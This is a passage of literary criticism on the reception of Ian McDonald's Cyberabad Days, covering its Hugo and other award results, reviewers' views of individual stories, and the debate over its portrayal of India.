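The Hugo vote was closer. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention rank the nominees. When the story in last place drops out, its ballots go to those voters' next choices. The World Science Fiction Society's official count, *The Hugo Awards 2007* (2007), shows Mike Resnick's "All the Things You Are" leading McDonald's "The Djinn's Wife" by 103 first preferences to 96. McDonald moved ahead when Paolo Bacigalupi's "Yellow Card Man" dropped out. Geoff Ryman's "Pol Pot's Beautiful Daughter" was eliminated last, and 75 of its 120 ballots went to McDonald and 22 to Resnick, for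 a final score of 219 to 145. McDonald won largely on ballots from voters whose first choice was another story. Resnick came fourth once the lower places were counted, one vote ahead of Bacigalupi.

"Vishnu at the Cat Circus" did less well. Aussiecon 4's *2010 Hugo Awards Voting and Nominations* (2010) puts it fourth of six on first preferences but fifth in the final order, because Nancy Kress's "Act One" beat it by 330 votes to 307 for fourth place. *Hugo novellas wrap-up*, a post on the blog From the Heart of Europe, instead ranked McDonald's novella second and the winner, "Palimpsest", last.

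*Cyberabad Days* received the special citation for the Philip K. Dick Award, which a jury gives to science fiction first published in the United States as a paperback. The book was eligible despite its British hardcover because Pyr's American edition was a paperback. Norwescon's *Philip K Dick Award* lists seven nominees and records that the convention announced the citation on 2 April 2010. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Philip K Dick Award*, the special citation is second place, and in good years it comes with $500, half the winner's sum.

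Fantastic Fiction also lists the book as nominated for the 2010 British Fantasy and Locus awards for best collection, and its page on the *British Fantasy Award for Best Novella* records that it lost to Finch. Author Wars' page *The Djinn's Wife* lists that story as a nominee for the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award, the Locus poll and the readers' poll of Asimov's, the magazine that first published it. Author Wars also lists "The Little Goddess" as a nominee for the same three.

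Some sources get the Hugos wrong. Vector calls "The Little Goddess" a Hugo winner, but The Hugo Awards' *2006 Hugo Awards* lists it as a finalist that lost to Willis. Lightspeed dates McDonald's win to 2006, the year the winning story was published, but The Hugo Awards' *2007 Hugo Awards* lists the win at the 2007 convention in Yokohama.

### Which stories reviewers preferred

Reviewers mostly liked the book but disagreed about which story was best. Vector's reviewer chose the novella, calling it "one of the best things I've read all year". Gizmodo's reviewer thought "The Djinn's Wife" and "The Little Goddess" were probably the strongest, citing their treatment of the changing relations between humans and aeais. *Review of Cyberabad Days by Ian McDonald* gave its highest praise to all three, the last stories in the book, and described a couple of the others as reading like a writer trying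 out characters for a larger work.

Dan Hartland's review in Strange Horizons didn't rank the stories, but its warmest phrase for any one of them, "beautifully realised", described "The Little Goddess". Vector's reviewer found that story better on a second reading. It is probably the closest to a consensus favourite, but Abigail Nussbaum wrote in *The 2007 Hugo Award* (Asking the Wrong Questions, 2007) that, though fascinating and beautifully written, it felt like a retread of *River of Gods*.

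Hartland's main argument for the book is that its future grows out of existing cultures instead of replacing them. The engineered children, for example, are called Brahmins, an old Hindu word. People insult the "nutes", who chose to be made neither male nor female, by calling them hijras, the existing word for South Asia's third gender. Fantasy Literature's *Cyberabad Days by Ian McDonald* also values the book's picture of the future more than its prose or plots.

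In Psychopomp's *Cyberabad Days by Ian McDonald*, the novelist Holly Phillips compared the book with the cyberpunk of William Gibson and Neal Stephenson but noted that McDonald seldom writes about the hackers. His protagonists are a few steps removed from the people who make the technology, and they must live with whatever those people build or break. "The Little Goddess" fits this description well, since Ashok breeds the aeais but the protagonist is his courier.

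Phillips also criticized "Kyle Meets the River" for seeming superficial beside the other stories, though she allowed that this might suit its subject, a foreign boy who understands little of what he sees. She found Vishnu's narration self-conscious and "a bit sticky to wade through" in places. Vector considered "The Dust Assassin" the weakest story and found it too long for what it covers, though it isn't long.

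*2010 Hugo nominee, novella* gave the novella its harshest review, a B-. The blogger admired the density of the world but doubted that so much would change within a lifetime and wasn't sure the novella stands on its own. Hugo voters who hadn't read *River of Gods* may have shared that last doubt, although ballots don't record reasons.

### The quarrel over "The Djinn's Wife"

"The Djinn's Wife", the story with the most prizes, also drew the sharpest disagreement. Tangent Online's *Hugo and I Go* called it "sumptuous" and treated it as a paranormal romance, a love story with a supernatural partner. John DeNardo of the website SF Signal called it a "lackluster reading experience", but Wikipedia's *The Djinn's Wife*, which quotes him, doesn't give his reasons.

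Two bloggers who worked through the 2007 ballot did give reasons for their opinions. Chad Orzel, in *Hugo Nominees*, enjoyed the atmosphere and some of the set pieces but thought that Esha mostly does things because the author needs something to happen. He still ranked the story second of the five, a long way behind Ryman's. Kate Nepveu, who was angrier, wrote in Steelypips' *2007 Hugo Award Nominees* that the characters do stupid things that fit gender stereotypes, apparently to prove some larger point, and that the story reminded her of the treatment of women in the *One Thousand and One Nights*.

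Nussbaum finds a motive in Esha's character, which partly answers Orzel. Esha grew up in a slum, and only her talent and ambition keep her out of it. She is tired of having to please people and sees Rao as a way out. This reading is a weaker answer to Nepveu's objection, because Nussbaum also sees the old Bluebeard pattern in the plot, in which a wife breaks with convention in her choice of husband and is punished for it.

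The ending also divided readers. On the last page the narrator turns out to be Esha's daughter, and in the final sentence she senses the breath of djinns. Nepveu, who hadn't read McDonald's novel *River of Gods*, took this as a hint that the daughter would have a romance with an aeai too, and disliked it. A commenter who knew the novel replied that the high-level aeais have left for another universe by then, so the romantic daughter must be imagining the whispers. The commenter's reading fits the setting better, but someone who has read only the story is unlikely to arrive at it.

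### How little they wrote about the AI ban

Reviews of the collection discuss India far more than the law on AI. Neither Vector's review nor Hartland's mentions the ban. Gizmodo's only reference to it is the word "illegal", which describes the aeais in the courier's head. Phillips notes that AI frightens a lot of people in these stories, but doesn't mention any government response. Outlook India's *Cyberabad Days* mentions aeais that make soap operas, and Nilanjana Roy's newspaper column *From Dune to Cyberabad* (2009) mentions aeais that help marriage bureaus.

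*Techno Tradition*, a review in the Indian magazine Open, mentions a treaty against aeais above a certain complexity, but it wrongly names Bharat as the signatory instead of Awadh.

Critics who took more interest in the law were usually writing about the novel or a single story, as in Vector's 2006 discussion of the 2.8 limit. Nussbaum discussed what the ban is about in the most depth. She writes that in "The Djinn's Wife", Awadh plans to outlaw aeais of human complexity or above to win American support for its dam. This ties the ban to the water war more directly than the trade deal in "The Little Goddess" does. She reads the marriage as another test of whether humans and artificial minds can live together, and doesn't sound hopeful about the result.

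The imbalance is understandable, because only two of the seven stories show Awadh adopting the Hamilton Acts, and reviewers had plenty else to fill a page. The setting was also novel, and Hartland recalled that almost every published review of *River of Gods* had commented on it at length.

### Whose India is it?

McDonald is an outsider in India, and reviewers disagreed about how much this matters. Gizmodo expected some readers to be uneasy about an author who "knows India only as a tourist", and compared this with the discomfort over *Slumdog Millionaire*, a film about Mumbai by the British director Danny Boyle. It still concluded that McDonald should write about India if he wants to, since the Indian producer Ismail Merchant had made some of the most memorable films about white British people. Gizmodo didn't point to anything that McDonald gets wrong. (Its own review calls the Nepali heroine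 of "The Little Goddess" Tibetan.)

Outlook India's reviewer was blunter, calling McDonald a storyteller, "not an expert on India", who doesn't much care whether facts and names are right. The reviewer listed the familiar props: auto-rickshaws, slums, hijras, politicians and arranged marriages. The reviewer still enjoyed the sweep of McDonald's imagination, but advised anyone who minds the details to stay away. The review would be more persuasive with an example of a mistake, and it wrongly places Bharat's soap-opera industry in Awadh.

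Roy gave the example of "fields of dhal", where an Indian would more likely name the crop, masoor, a kind of lentil. Roy considered such slips minor, the sort a gora (a white foreigner) makes, and found the future India "incredibly recognisable". Open liked that McDonald makes no concessions to Western readers and leaves words such as "jharokha" (an overhanging balcony) unexplained.

The mistake about lentils is easy to correct, but the charge that McDonald uses India as a spectacle for people who live elsewhere is harder to answer. Hartland concedes much of it, saying that the stories are about India but not of it, are largely for Western readers, and use the country for other purposes. But Hartland argues in McDonald's defence that he knows this. Kyle, the American consultant's son, finds India "very very cool" but realises that nothing there connects with his own life, so he remains a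 guest.

This defence seems rather weak to me. Kyle's self-awareness doesn't obviously apply to the other six stories, whose protagonists are Indian or Nepali and don't see themselves as tourists. Phillips has a better defence. In her reading, everyone in McDonald's India is an insider in one circle and an outsider in another, as the little goddess is when her village shuns her. An outside author may be well placed to notice such boundaries, though that wouldn't excuse a careless portrait.

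Two critics thought the exoticism was partly deliberate. Vector's reviewer saw "The Djinn's Wife" as playing with the idea of India as a place for outlandish tales, because it hides the narrator's identity until the end. Nussbaum argued that McDonald stresses the fantastic side of India to show how people force anything truly alien into familiar shapes, as Esha's neighbours might call a program a djinn. Both readings fit the story, though McDonald can question exotic images of India and still benefit from their appeal.

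The fullest academic treatment here is Suparno Banerjee's *Crossing the Border* (2016), an article in Science Fiction Studies. Banerjee argues that *River of Gods* and *Cyberabad Days* depart from the Orientalism of mainstream Western science fiction, which tends to depict the East as exotic and backward. He draws on theories of cross-cultural representation by Shameem Black and Peter Heehs, and defends McDonald's approach as empathetic despite its flaws. He thinks a writer needs a deep understanding of the culture, but warns that relying too heavily on "native informants", people whom outsiders treat as spokesmen for a whole culture, can create false expectations.

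Asked in the Lightspeed interview how readers in the countries he writes about had responded, McDonald said that complaints usually come from Westerners and that several Indian reviews had amounted to "Not bad for a gora", which he took as praise. The published reviews partly support him. Roy's review and the one in Open were warm, and Gizmodo's was uneasy, but Outlook India's reviewer also complained. By Banerjee's reasoning, none of these reviewers could settle the matter on behalf of India.

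McDonald had noticed that American science fiction ignored South Asia, and said that he "saw a gap in the market". He also said that a conservative society is easier and more fun to write about than a liberal one, because the characters have more to push against. That remark might worry a critic of Orientalism more than a factual error such as a misnamed crop, although it applies equally to novels about Victorian England.

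Roy was more interested in what the book could do for Indian writers. India had its own science fiction long before McDonald wrote about the country, especially in Bengal and Maharashtra. The Bengali writer Premendra Mitra had written about monstrous ants overrunning cities in South America, and Roy saw McDonald's stories set in India as returning the compliment. But openly Indian science fiction sold less well abroad than work with a Western setting, and the writer Anil Menon had advised Indian authors to look for readers at home. Roy hoped McDonald's success would open the door "a crack wider", and thought it would take several more writers like him before foreign publishers accepted science fiction set in the developing world.

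Vandana Singh, the other author in Hartland's review, shows the difficulty. She grew up in New Delhi and had written many of her stories for an American audience. An American press published her far-future novella *Distances*, but her collection directed towards India, *The Woman Who Thought She Was a Planet*, came from Zubaan, an Indian publisher working with Penguin. McDonald's Indian stories, by contrast, had publishers in both New York State and London.
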